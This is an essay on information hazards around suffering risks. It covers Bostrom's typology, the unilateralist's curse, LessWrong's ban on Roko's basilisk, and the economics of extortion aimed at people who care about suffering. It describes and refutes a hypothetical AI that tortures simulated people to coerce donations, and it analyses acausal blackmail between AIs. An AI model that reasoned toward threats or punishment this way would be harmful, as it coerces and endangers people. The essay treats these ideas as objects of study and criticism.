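# Information Hazards and Psychological Costs of Discussing Suffering Risks

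## What information hazards and suffering risks are

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future with suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering there has been so far. A small number of researchers study how such futures could come about and how to prevent them. Some of them also worry that publishing descriptions of these futures might make them more likely or harm readers. A risk of harm from spreading true information is called an "information hazard".

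### Suffering risks and the ethics behind them

The usual definition of suffering risks, written by the researchers David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in 2016, is "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that "significant" is relative to the amount of expected future suffering that life from Earth may have some control over. A terrible event on one planet may therefore not qualify if the future is large enough.

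DiGiovanni's plainest example is a civilization that spreads to other stars and relies on the labour of digital minds. If those minds can suffer (philosophers disagree about whether they could), and if designing minds that don't suffer costs more, the owners may not bother. Nobody in this example wants the suffering. Slavery worked in a similar way, as does factory farming, which grew from at least 10 billion land animals killed a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Other s-risks are deliberate, such as a sadistic dictator gaining control of powerful technology or one side in a conflict creating suffering as a tactic. The fear of giving somebody ideas applies mainly to the deliberate kind, since a civilization could neglect its digital workers without ever having read about s-risks.

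Nobody knows how likely s-risks are. In its profile *S-risks*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. It also estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

Many arguments for working on s-risks draw on suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. One of these views, negative utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one that minimizes suffering. A person can care about s-risks without accepting any of these views, because almost every moral view counts extreme suffering as bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which does much of the research on s-risks, was called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) until March 2020. CLR also replaced FRI's parent organization,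 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose name is now used only for the legal entities (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may do harm or enable someone to do harm. Because an information hazard is a risk, a paper on a dangerous-looking technology can be one even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The victim can be anyone. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* criticizes the frequent use of the term only for ideas that hurt whoever learns them, which leaves out the most important cases, such as a weapon design that harms millions who never read it.

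Bostrom also limits the definition to true information, because the ways false information hurts people are mostly obvious. A false idea is therefore not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, however much it distresses someone. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the forum LessWrong banned from discussion, falls outside the definition if its argument fails.

One of Bostrom's own examples complicates this. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and obeys whatever it commands, but he doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water. The command is bad advice, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this could harm Bob. By the same reasoning, the fact that a philosopher has argued for X can be hazardous information even when X is false. Almost any harmful idea could then be treated as an information hazard, whether or not it is true. It seems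 better to ask separately whether an idea is true and whether hearing it would do harm. For s-risks, we often can't yet tell whether the idea is true, since most of the scenarios are conjectures about the distant future.

Bostrom's typology has some thirty entries. Five of them matter for s-risks.

An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable physicist who knows that fission can drive a bomb can figure out the rest with enough work. The s-risk counterpart would be the idea that someone could extract concessions from a compassionate opponent by threatening to create minds that suffer. A sufficiently powerful agent wouldn't need a blueprint to act on it.

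An attention hazard can exist even when the idea is already public. There are many ways of doing harm, and a discussion that picks out the worst ones shortens an adversary's search. For example, a paper that ranked the worst possible futures by severity would help a sadist choose among them, even if every scenario came from old science fiction. The fact that an idea is already on the internet therefore doesn't fully justify publishing it. But the hazard doesn't fully justify a ban, because bans also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it.

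In a signalling hazard, the harm comes from what speaking reveals, or seems to reveal, about the speaker. Some topics attract crackpots, so serious researchers who take them up may unfairly lose standing. If the most able people stay away for that reason, society loses the research they would have done. S-risks are an obvious candidate because discussions of them involve galactic civilizations and digital torment. CLR met a mild version of this hazard when it chose its name. It left out "suffering" partly because academics tend to associate the word with direct charity or activism, and they received a neutral name better.

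Bob's scripture illustrates an ideological hazard, in which an idea combines with a person's false beliefs or incomplete knowledge and leads them to do harm that nobody intended. DiGiovanni describes the s-risk version. A reader comes to accept that suffering has priority, adopts a naive policy of minimizing as much of it as possible, and applies that policy with a mistaken understanding of the world. The reader can then make things worse by their own standards. Because the danger comes from incomplete knowledge, Bostrom suggests that the best response to some ideological hazards is more information. A reader is probably safer encountering the case for preventing suffering alongside the case for cooperation and caution than encountering it alone.

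Last, a psychological-reaction hazard is the risk that information makes its receiver sad, disappointed or otherwise worse off. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has just died in a distant war. If the letter reporting his death comes late, she dies in peace. A reader who becomes convinced that astronomical suffering is possible, and who can do little about it, is in a position comparable to hers if the letter comes in time. Bostrom adds that calling the news a hazard doesn't settle whether she would be better off without it. She may need to change her will, and some people hold that being ignorant of the facts that matter most to one's life makes that life worse.

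### How talking, or not talking, might do harm

Applied to s-risks, these hazards give four ways in which discussion might do damage:

1. It prompts a malicious actor, who finds in the discussion an idea or a target that he would otherwise have missed.
2. It changes what is worth threatening. Extortion means threatening to make someone worse off than they would otherwise be unless they hand something over, and it pays only if the extortionist knows what the victim cares about. People who announce that they care above all about preventing suffering have supplied that knowledge.
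3. It moves a reader to act destructively, in the sincere belief that the act reduces suffering.
4. It distresses the reader.

These hazards call for different evidence and different precautions. Nobody alive today can cause suffering on a cosmic scale, so the first two depend mostly on what future agents will be like and whether they will learn anything from present-day writing. Destructive action requires only one reader with ordinary means. Distress can occur without anyone acting maliciously, and it presumably falls hardest on conscientious people, including the researchers. Removing technical detail from a paper may hinder a malicious actor without helping a frightened reader.

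Silence about suffering risks also does harm, because it is hard to recruit people to work on a problem without describing it. The field has fewer than 50 people, so each person whom secrecy keeps out is a loss of more than two percent of the workforce. People often cite Bostrom's paper in favour of caution, but he writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. Ignorance also has dangers, which are often greater than those of knowledge. He also warns that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom access to secrets is a source of status and power.

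The two kinds of cost are not equally visible. If a publication inspires a crime, someone may trace the connection. If a paper goes unwritten and a risk goes unstudied for ten years, there is no incident to investigate. That makes it easy to undercount the cost of silence. (It is also easy to exaggerate it, since nobody can check what the missing paper would have achieved.)

There are many options between publishing everything and suppressing it. Bostrom mentions investing less in certain lines of research and choosing a suitable format and context for what one publishes. The 2019 guidelines, two paired documents on writing about the long-term future, are an attempt at such rules.

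### The unilateralist's curse

Usually the author alone decides whether a piece is safe to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is a problem even when every author means well.

Suppose ten people independently arrive at an idea that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty people, it is about 88%. In general, if N people each err with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The outcome depends on the person most optimistic about publishing, even if the other nine judge correctly. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where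 the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value wins it and pays too much.

In the fuller model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, there is about an even chance that at least one person in a group of four goes ahead. If it is three standard deviations below, the chance is only about 1% even in a group of ten. The curse is therefore mainly a problem in borderline cases. Almost nobody will mistakenly decide that something plainly catastrophic is worth publishing, unless the subject is so uncertain that the errors are huge. With s-risks, they may well be.

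Consulting others first helps a lot. Suppose each of the ten shows the draft to one outsider, who also errs 10% of the time but independently, and publishes only if both judge it safe. Each author's chance of a mistake falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance that anyone publishes falls from 65% to just under 10%. A majority vote among the original ten would work even better, because six or more of them would have to make the same mistake, which happens about once in 7,000 cases. An author can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple version of the model, two people should each act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only if it exceeds one standard deviation.

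All of these figures hold only if people err independently, and in a field this small they probably don't, because they read the same essays and know the same colleagues. If ten people's judgements were perfectly correlated, the chance of a wrong publication would be 10% rather than 65%, so the curse would vanish. The benefit of consultation would vanish too, since a colleague would repeat the author's mistake. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the argument, describes a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru. Acting on the guru's view looks like acting with broad consent, though it rests on a single judgement. An author needs a reader who might disagree, and pressure to conform makes such readers scarcer.

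A single veto can be mistaken too. In the reverse of the earlier example, the essay would do good, but ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any one of them can block it. The chance that it is blocked is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. There is one reason to favour caution, since an author can publish a withheld essay later but cannot recall it once it is out. Still, a rule of publishing only if nobody objects lets the most pessimistic reviewer decide the outcome, as the most optimistic author could before.

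The essay mainly objects, on historical grounds, that people already defer to their group, fear punishment and protect their careers, and that a further principle of conformity would add to these pressures. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their principle in the past would have made the world better. They raise the difficult case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, but neither side has counted how many there were of each.

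Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, more usefully ties the argument to whether later checks exist to catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the problem. The curse matters where there are no such checks, and Armstrong lists rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, placing future artificial intelligence in all three groups. Writing about s-risks fits this description fairly well, since a blog post needs nobody's approval.

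Asking people whether an idea should be shared already shares it with them. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues propose an imaginary vote, in which an author publishes only if they judge that a majority of those able to publish would be in favour. The method depends on how accurately the author guesses what the others think.

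## LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, that a future AI might punish people who knew it was possible but didn't do enough to help build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned the subject for more than five years. He feared that the idea would distress readers and might expose them to extortion. The argument almost certainly doesn't work, and the ban probably helped make it famous.

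### The argument in the post

Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July. The burden was guilt about money. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical history of the affair, Roko had written the day before about donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit behind LessWrong. Some of the donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving too much away.

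The institute hoped to see an AI that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress, a design that Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition". Roko's argument was about what this well-meaning AI might do:

1. The AI would save a great many lives. About 150,000 people die every day, so it would want to exist as early as possible.
2. It would therefore want people in its past to have given everything they could to reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.
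3. It can't send them a message, but some of them can work out in advance what it would do. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew about the risks and held money back, they will give more.
4. Only an AI that really would punish gives them a reason to expect punishment, so the AI has a motive to go through with it. If the people are dead by then, it can punish simulated copies of them.
5. People who have thought about this argument are the best placed to anticipate the AI, so it would target them in particular. Those who never heard of it would be safe.

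The name comes from the last step. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" had already used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

Roko meant the argument as an objection to the institute's plans, though many retellings present it as an appeal for donations. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this design, and in the comments he asked for one that could not use negative incentives against people working on existential risk. He suggested that readers who were already worried buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer wins, and Roko thought this would count as keeping their side of the bargain. When someone asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

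### The reasons Yudkowsky gave

Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, the explanation that LessWrong eventually published, reproduces Yudkowsky's reply. He wrote much of it in capitals and called Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post because it gave people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. He wrote that only thinking about a blackmailer in sufficient detail can create such a motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail, and he wasn't sure that he did either. His advice, which has become the standard answer, was to accept mutually beneficial deals with distant agents and ignore their blackmail. But nobody had proved this answer correct, and he wanted people to avoid the subject until somebody did.

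Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped.

Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly posted it on the public internet. He said he had never thought Roko's own version might be right, but he worried that some variant might survive the obvious objections. Since nobody would benefit from reading any variant, he saw no reason to take even a small chance. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish, and elsewhere he called the removal "a huge mistake".

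The two accounts are partly consistent, since Yudkowsky already gave the standard answer in his 2010 reply and doubted that anyone was in real danger. But in the same reply he told readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things", and he did not say that Roko's scenario was wrong. He later listed that omission among his errors. In 2010 he considered distress to readers sufficient reason for the ban by itself, but it plays a much smaller part in his later account. It was easy to conclude from the 2010 texts that he believed in the basilisk, but outsiders who did so were wrong if his own account is accurate.

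### Five years of enforcement

Moderators removed further comments on the subject, sometimes without telling their authors. In December 2010, a commenter on *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong thread about academic jobs, described making a single comment about Roko's post and being puzzled that nobody answered. The commenter had asked to be told if the comment went too far, so that they could edit it, but learned that it had been deleted only by checking.

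The deleted discussions were generally full of counterarguments, according to RationalWiki, so the ban made it harder for a worried reader to find out why most people weren't worried. RationalWiki's editors had mentioned the basilisk when almost nobody else on the internet was discussing it, and distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help. The editors wrote their article on the basilisk in response.

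LessWrong loosened the ban before lifting it in October 2015. About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky took part in an uncensored thread on Reddit. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and LessWrong users discussed it at length under the post *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. Yudkowsky told them that the official policy was still to talk about it somewhere else, but that he felt too lethargic to delete the thread.

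### Why the argument fails

By the time the AI exists, the people in its past have either helped or not helped. Torturing them would use resources and could not cause a donation in 2010. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent should choose its actions by what they cause, so an AI following it would not punish anyone.

Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a rival to causal decision theory. The two theories give different advice in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose that the players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so a causal decision theorist defects against its copy and both get $1. Under timeless decision theory, the player should cooperate because the copy will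 do whatever the player does, and both get $10. A deal or threat is called "acausal" when the parties have no contact and each acts only on a prediction of what the other would do. Roko reasoned that if agents can make such deals across time, a later agent can also blackmail an earlier one.

Even on this theory, the AI gains nothing from punishment unless people predicted it and gave in. Suppose the AI loses c by punishing one person and gains b from each person who gives in, and that a fraction q of the people it threatens foresee the punishment and give in. The threat benefits the AI on average only if qb is greater than (1 − q)c. If nobody gives in, the AI loses c on every person it punishes, so it has no reason to threaten someone with a settled policy of refusing.

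An AI that could predict every individual perfectly would never punish anyone, because those who would give in to the threat would already have done so, and threatening the rest would be pointless. It would punish people only if it couldn't tell the two groups apart. In that case, refusing to give in protects a person less, because punishing someone may take very little of a superintelligence's resources. If the AI gains a million times as much from one person giving in as it loses by punishing one person, the threat benefits it as long as roughly one person in a million gives in.

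Yudkowsky has illustrated how a policy can remove the incentive, though in a discussion of agents that race to commit themselves first, not in reply to Roko. In his example, two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so the other person would have done better to ask for $5, however firmly they had committed themselves beforehand.

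Another problem seems to me more serious for the basilisk because it doesn't depend on getting decision theory right. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment and hand over their money, after which it needn't punish anyone. To rule out a bluff, a person would have to know in detail how the AI reasons. Two AIs that badly wanted to cooperate might learn this much about each other. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. In the formula, q is about zero because nobody can foresee the punishment.

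One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping to build its rival, so the fear is no guide to action. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God in case he exists, since another god might punish that worship. Roko made the comparison himself in 2020. Yudkowsky added that an AI that shared human values would not torture people for failing to donate, and put the probability that it would at about zero.

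RationalWiki lists a dozen assumptions behind the basilisk, including that the AI could reconstruct a close copy of a dead person and that the person should care about the copy's pain as if it were their own. If just ten of these were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten held would be about one in a thousand, and several look far less likely than 50%.

### What remains in dispute

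These objections leave open whether agents that really can predict one another might blackmail each other. In the xkcd thread, a commenter called Jiro argued that an AI might commit itself, before finding out who refuses, to punishing those who do. Punishing them would waste resources, but the AI might gain more from the people who obeyed out of fear. People could commit themselves to refusing first, but Jiro doubted that most humans can bind themselves so firmly. Another commenter, bogus, answered that commitment adds nothing when both sides act only on predictions, and that if people refuse, nobody builds such an AI anyway. Jiro replied that people might build the AI for other reasons and that it might decide to punish only after it was built, but the two did not settle the matter.

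Meanwhile, the ban had provoked a user into blackmailing LessWrong's moderators. In December 2010 the user announced in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that seven weeks earlier they had committed to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever LessWrong censored a post. According to RationalWiki, they planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers to make some harmful regulation slightly more likely. Taken literally, an extra one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths at the 2010 population. Yudkowsky deleted a post anyway, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat twenty minutes later. The user denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a law, which also changes what people gain or lose by their actions. Yudkowsky did not give in, as his own theory recommends, but a policy of refusing protects people only from blackmailers who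 respond to it, and this user went ahead anyway.

Nobody has shown formally that an agent following timeless decision theory, or the updateless decision theory that the cryptographer Wei Dai later developed, would give in to blackmail. According to the Alignment Forum article, nobody has worked out a general solution that rules out blackmail either. If agents following these theories could be blackmailed, that would be a reason to doubt that the theories are right.

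A later LessWrong essay, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, examines whether the counterarguments protect an ordinary reader, who is not an ideal agent. People can't commit themselves as reliably as a computer program might, but the same limitations prevent them from modelling a superintelligence well enough for its threat to work on them. The open problem matters mainly for future AIs that can inspect one another's code, and so for the wider question of whether caring about suffering invites extortion.

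### What is known about harm to readers

The most specific report of harm comes from Roko's post itself. He wrote that somebody at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about the scenario to the point of terrible nightmares. The post cannot have caused these nightmares, since they came before it. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* misattributes the sentence about them to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko.

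Yudkowsky's deletion notice, which refers to damage to "at least some readers", is better evidence about the post, but he did not say how many readers or describe the damage. RationalWiki also doesn't say how many emails its editors received. The only named sufferer is Roko himself, who left the site after the deletion and returned briefly some months later to write that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He described them as tools for inflicting a great deal of potential harm on oneself, with a probability of something like 1 in 500. By the post's logic, that chance of being tortured would be frightening, so arguments that the basilisk is merely unlikely would not have reassured him much.

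The only figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, which RationalWiki reports. The question was whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt no anxiety | 1,275 | 79.4% |
| Had felt some, but only as a person who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had felt some, without that qualification | 142 | 8.8% |

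About one respondent in five had felt some anxiety. The respondents chose to take part, so the share among all readers could be higher or lower, and "any sort of anxiety" covers everything from brief unease to months of dread. By 2016 most respondents had probably heard about the ban along with the argument. Some may have been frightened mainly because a well-known expert on AI risk had thought the idea too dangerous to discuss.

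It is unclear how many people believed the argument. RationalWiki reports that some commenters on the original post complained that reading it had put them in danger, but also that the comments contained extensive refutations. The Alignment Forum article describes the argument as broadly rejected from the start. It also points out that outlets that portrayed LessWrong's users as believers had no evidence except the moderators' behaviour. However, the ban had made better evidence hard to collect.

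### Whether the ban spread the idea

The history of the basilisk fits the pattern of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki mocking LessWrong for censoring an idea as too horrible to know. RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years, because LessWrong's users weren't allowed to give their own version. In 2014 Slate ran an article calling the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". That November, a LessWrong user who searched for the basilisk found RationalWiki at the top of the results and nothing from Yudkowsky on the first page.

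The idea later reached people with no interest in decision theory. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* cites it as his reason for working on an AI. It also brought the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

We can't know how many of these people would have heard of the basilisk if Yudkowsky had left the post alone. LessWrong's users had posted plenty of other far-fetched extrapolations from the site's ideas, and according to RationalWiki almost all of them were forgotten after a few downvotes, so the basilisk might have been too. But a machine that will torture you for having read about it is an unusually catchy idea, and people enjoy passing on supposedly harmful links. The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011 but only began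 to trend on Google in late 2012, so the ban may have delayed the publicity. The cases of suppression we remember are also mostly failures, because if a moderator quietly deletes a dangerous post and it never resurfaces, nobody outside hears about it.

The decision looks poor even if the ban didn't cause the publicity. Yudkowsky later argued that the post had no upside, so any chance of harm was enough to condemn it. But Roko was pointing out a possible flaw in a design for a superintelligent AI. If the flaw was real, the people who wanted to build that AI badly needed to know about it, though he could have told them privately. People had also already read the post, so Yudkowsky had to compare the harm of leaving it up with the harm of removing it, and an angry public deletion was likely to attract more readers to any surviving copies.

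He also held that experts should never discuss an information hazard, even to explain why it fails, because somebody might then find a way to fix the flaw. In 2014 he finally described some of the obstacles to the basilisk, but he did so reluctantly and withheld others. This rule might be sensible for a weapon design, but here it denied reassurance to the people the ban was supposed to protect, because they couldn't see the objections.

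The ban still damages Yudkowsky's reputation and the credibility of his warnings about AI. In July 2026, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* presented the basilisk as an unhinged belief from the website of a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book on the dangers of superintelligence. The post quoted LessWrong's own description of the ban as evidence.

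## Whether publicly caring about suffering invites extortion

People who announce that preventing suffering, wherever it occurs, matters most to them might make some of it more likely, because an extortionist could threaten to create suffering unless they hand over money or power. The victims would be others, perhaps digital minds the extortionist builds for the purpose, whereas Roko's basilisk supposedly threatened readers with their own torture.

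### Scruples as a lever

In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) analyses a philosophical version of this problem. A villain has taken fifty hostages and credibly threatens to kill them all unless you kill one innocent person she has a grudge against. You are in no danger yourself. The villain relies entirely on your unwillingness to let the hostages die, so her threat would have no effect on someone who didn't care about them.

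Bazargan calls this "hacking" a person's aims. The villain sets things up so that you would achieve your goals better if you didn't have them. You want innocent people to be safe, and that gives her a reason to endanger them. Ordinary blackmail is similar, since a blackmailer couldn't threaten an adulterer who didn't mind exposure. But the adulterer may refuse to pay, because the interests he sacrifices are his own, while you may not refuse the villain if morality requires you to choose the lesser harm.

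The villain has little leverage over someone who believes that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences, because that person won't kill one to save fifty. But this belief doesn't protect them if the villain asks for money instead. Bazargan briefly mentions a villain who will kill an innocent person unless you pay her a thousand dollars, and sets the case aside as only "partial" moral coercion, because paying wrongs nobody else. Extortion over s-risks would probably look more like this case. Few people have an absolute rule against handing over money, so almost anyone who cares about strangers is a possible target.

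People who hold suffering-focused views may be more vulnerable to extortion than most because their concern grows in proportion to the amount of suffering. Many people react about as strongly to a threat against a thousand strangers as to one against a million. If someone thinks a thousand times as much suffering is a thousand times as bad, an extortionist can keep increasing the pressure on them by threatening more of it.

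### When extortion pays

Tobias Baumann, an s-risk researcher, works through an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
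| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Baumann suggests that extortion works well only under three conditions:

1. Alice can gain more than she can lose. Here she can gain $1,000 and lose $500, a ratio of 2.
2. Bob loses less by paying than he would lose on top of that by refusing. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing would cost a further $9,000, a ratio of about 0.11.
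3. The threat harms Bob more than it costs Alice. It would destroy $10,000 of his money for $500 of hers, a ratio of 20.

If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2 and Bob could reasonably doubt that she was serious. If she demanded $9,000, the second ratio would rise to 9 and Bob might as well refuse. When the demand is for money, as here, the first two conditions imply the third. They require a demand larger than Alice's cost and smaller than half of Bob's possible loss, so his loss must be more than twice her cost. Any demand between $500 and $5,000 satisfies all three conditions.

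Baumann offers these conditions as rules of thumb, but the same numbers give an exact break-even point. Suppose that Bob refuses with probability f and that Alice always presses the button when he does. On average the threat earns her

1,000(1 − f) − 500f = 1,000 − 1,500f dollars,

which is positive only if f is less than 2/3. This is the same test as for the basilisk: a threat that could gain G or lose L pays only if the chance of refusal is below G/(G + L). Baumann's first condition, that G is larger than L, therefore amounts to saying that the threat pays even if Bob is as likely to refuse as to give in.

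The assumption that Alice always follows through is strong. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she would rather not press it unless she has a reputation to protect or has somehow committed herself in advance. But she may not need to press it every time. If Bob considers only this one threat, he should pay whenever he thinks the chance of her pressing the button is above 10%, because she is asking for 10% of $10,000. If Alice could commit to pressing it 11% of the time, she would profit on average from the threat unless Bob was more than about 95% likely to refuse.

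Bob can make extortion less attractive to Alice by threatening to retaliate. In Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500. The ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss drops from 2 to 0.4, and the break-even point falls from 67% to about 29%. If she thinks he is only 50% likely to retaliate, the break-even point is 40%. But retaliation is an awkward defence for people who want to prevent suffering, because they would need a response that hurts the extortionist without causing much suffering. Baumann warns that preparing counterthreats can look like preparing threats, and can escalate a conflict.

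Suppose that Alice threatens to spend $1 running a program full of suffering minds, and Bob would give everything he owns to prevent it. If she demands $1,000, she can expect to profit unless Bob is more than 99.9% likely to refuse. If cheap digital suffering ever becomes possible, it would favour the extortionist on all three of Baumann's ratios. Alice could also make a larger threat, though that would presumably cost more, and Baumann leaves open how large a threat a rational extortionist would choose.

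### What publicity gives away

Alice's threat depends on her knowing what Bob values. If she threatened to destroy something worth only $800 to him, he wouldn't pay $1,000 to save it. Baumann therefore counts hiding or misrepresenting one's values as a defence. He also sees a drawback to moral advocacy, because extortionists look for the most vulnerable victim, and spreading one's values may make them more likely to target those values instead of somebody else's.

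But an extortionist also needs a victim who has something worth taking. In another of Baumann's examples, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would annul it and erase his memory of it. She still can't extort him, because he has nothing she wants. The few dozen people who work on s-risks are in a similar position relative to a superintelligent AI. Cosmic-scale extortion would more plausibly target whoever controls large resources in the future, such as an AI acting for people with altruistic values.

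By then, an extortionist could probably learn the target's values from its behaviour or its code, so an old essay would add little. Advocacy today could matter more by changing how many powerful agents end up caring about suffering. If more of them do, more of them are worth threatening with it, but those who care also have more power to prevent it.

### What publicity makes possible

Some defences, such as a policy of never giving in, work only if extortionists know about them. Baumann illustrates this with the US government's public refusal to pay ransoms to terrorists. If terrorists capture an American journalist and demand $1 million, the government may value her life at far more than that, but paying would strengthen the terrorists and encourage other groups to take hostages. Announcing the policy also makes it harder to abandon, because a government that breaks its promise loses credibility.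 Even so, Baumann reports that only the US and the UK have kept to a G8 commitment not to pay, which all the major Western powers signed.

The same reasoning applies to Bob. If he always pays, and every payment has a 50% chance of bringing another demand for $1,000, he can expect to pay about $2,000 in total. Someone well known for caring about suffering might face many extortionists at once. Baumann tentatively thinks that such a "threat auction" would work badly for the extortionists, since nobody can satisfy them all and the target has more reason to refuse everyone.

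However, a policy of refusal is hardest to keep for those with the most to lose. Suppose that extortionists are sure to threaten Bob once if they know he will pay, which costs him $1,000. If they know he will refuse, a few reckless ones threaten him anyway and carry out the threat, which costs him $10,000. Refusing is better only if it deters more than nine threats in ten. If the threatened harm were a million times as bad as paying, the policy would have to deter all but one threat in a million. (This ignores the demands that paying invites later and what the extortionist does with the money, both of which favour refusal.) Someone who judges each act by its consequences will feel obliged to pay once threatened, and an extortionist who knows this may not believe that they would refuse.

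Extortionists can make commitments too, as in the dispute over the basilisk. Even if both sides could read each other's source code, Baumann finds it just as plausible that the extortionist's commitment would make the victim give in as that the victim's commitment to refuse would prevent the threat. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, he lists as an open question how far a commitment to refuse can counter extortion. A commenter there points out that an extortionist could commit to making the threat without reading the victim's code. A published policy of refusal would not deter an extortionist who had committed to ignoring it.

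A policy of refusal also needs a definition of extortion. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that publicly changes its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad by its own standards. Blackmailers who believed it would never give in would probably leave it alone. But the AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance, and it is hard to write a goal that rules out giving in to blackmail but permits bribes. Baumann notes that even a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion of a pure egoist, who would not otherwise have helped.

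Openness also lets people find allies. Those who share a value can promise to defend one another, and a threat against a widely shared value may hurt the extortionist too. Extorting a whole group at once is also difficult. If Alice makes the same demand of ten people with identical values, each will hope the others pay, and anyone who pays risks seeing the threat carried out because someone else refused. But if the ten don't coordinate, she can approach them one at a time. Baumann suggests ransomware may be an example of this.

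People can oppose extortion without sharing the value under threat. Most people might be indifferent to the torture of simulated minds and still object to extortion as such. Baumann considers this general disapproval particularly valuable because it protects rare values that few others would defend. He thinks laws against extortion are plausibly the most important thing preventing it today. Almost everyone has an interest in such rules as long as they don't know whether they will be a victim or an extortionist, though everyone would prefer that somebody else did the work of establishing them. This suggests that people who promote concern for suffering should promote opposition to extortion at the same time.

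### AI systems that know the worst outcome

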